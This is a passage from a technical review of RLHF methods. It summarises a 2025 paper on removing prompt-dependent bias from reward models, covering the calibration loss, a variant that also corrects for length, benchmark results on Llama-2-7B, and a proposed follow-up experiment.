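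Prompt bias calibration subtracts an estimated bias from the reward in PPO, but this bias depends on the prompt rather than the length of the response. In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Wang, Shi and colleagues note that preference pairs do not determine the constant added to all rewards for the same prompt. They argue that a reward model can associate this constant with the usual format of the answers, such as a technical article, and then give that format high scores even when a prompt asks for something else.

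Their method adds a linear layer that reads the reward model's representation of the prompt's last token and predicts a value $C(q)$. During reward model training, an extra loss makes $C(q)$ approximate the average score of the answers to that prompt:

$$\big(r(q,y_w) - C(q)\big)^2 + \big(r(q,y_l) - C(q)\big)^2.$$

PPO then uses $r(q,y) - C(q)$ as its reward. As with the contrastive reward of Shen and colleagues, subtracting $C(q)$ shifts all scores on a prompt equally, so it can't change their order or the optimal policy. In one example, where the prompt asks for an advertising phrase, the ordinary reward model ranks a technical article first, while the one trained with the extra loss ranks the advertisement first. That improvement must come from retraining the reward model.

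A second version also corrects for length. Like ODIN, it splits the score into a quality part and a length part, but it subtracts the predicted prompt average from each part before measuring that part's correlation with length. If the prediction is accurate, the covariance with length depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt. This resembles the centred regression described earlier, but it takes place during reward model training.

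Wang and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B by PPO with each reward model:

| Reward model | MMLU | DROP | BIG-Bench Hard | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.82 | 29.53 | 31.65 | 36.57 | 3.09 |
| ODIN | 42.29 | 29.82 | 32.01 | 39.43 | 3.12 |
| Prompt calibration | 43.84 | 31.61 | 30.99 | 38.50 | 2.98 |
| ODIN with prompt calibration | 45.56 | 32.04 | 31.32 | 40.80 | 3.21 |
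| Prompt and length calibration | 45.94 | 31.57 | 32.04 | 38.75 | 3.67 |

Prompt calibration alone gave mixed results. The joint version had the best MT-Bench score by a clear margin. Wang and colleagues say that the joint version also beat the simple combination with ODIN on the first four benchmarks, but the combination has a higher average on those benchmarks, 37.4 against 37.1. The results suggest that accounting for differences between prompts helps a length correction, but they come from one older language model. The correction also changes the reward model's weights, so the results don't show how a residual computed after training would perform.

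A direct test would not be hard to run, since the code for the GRPO experiment is public and replacing its penalty with a value read from a fitted curve would be a small change. A useful test would compare the uncorrected score, a frozen curve, a refitted curve and a fixed penalty chosen to give the same final length, all at similar KL divergence.
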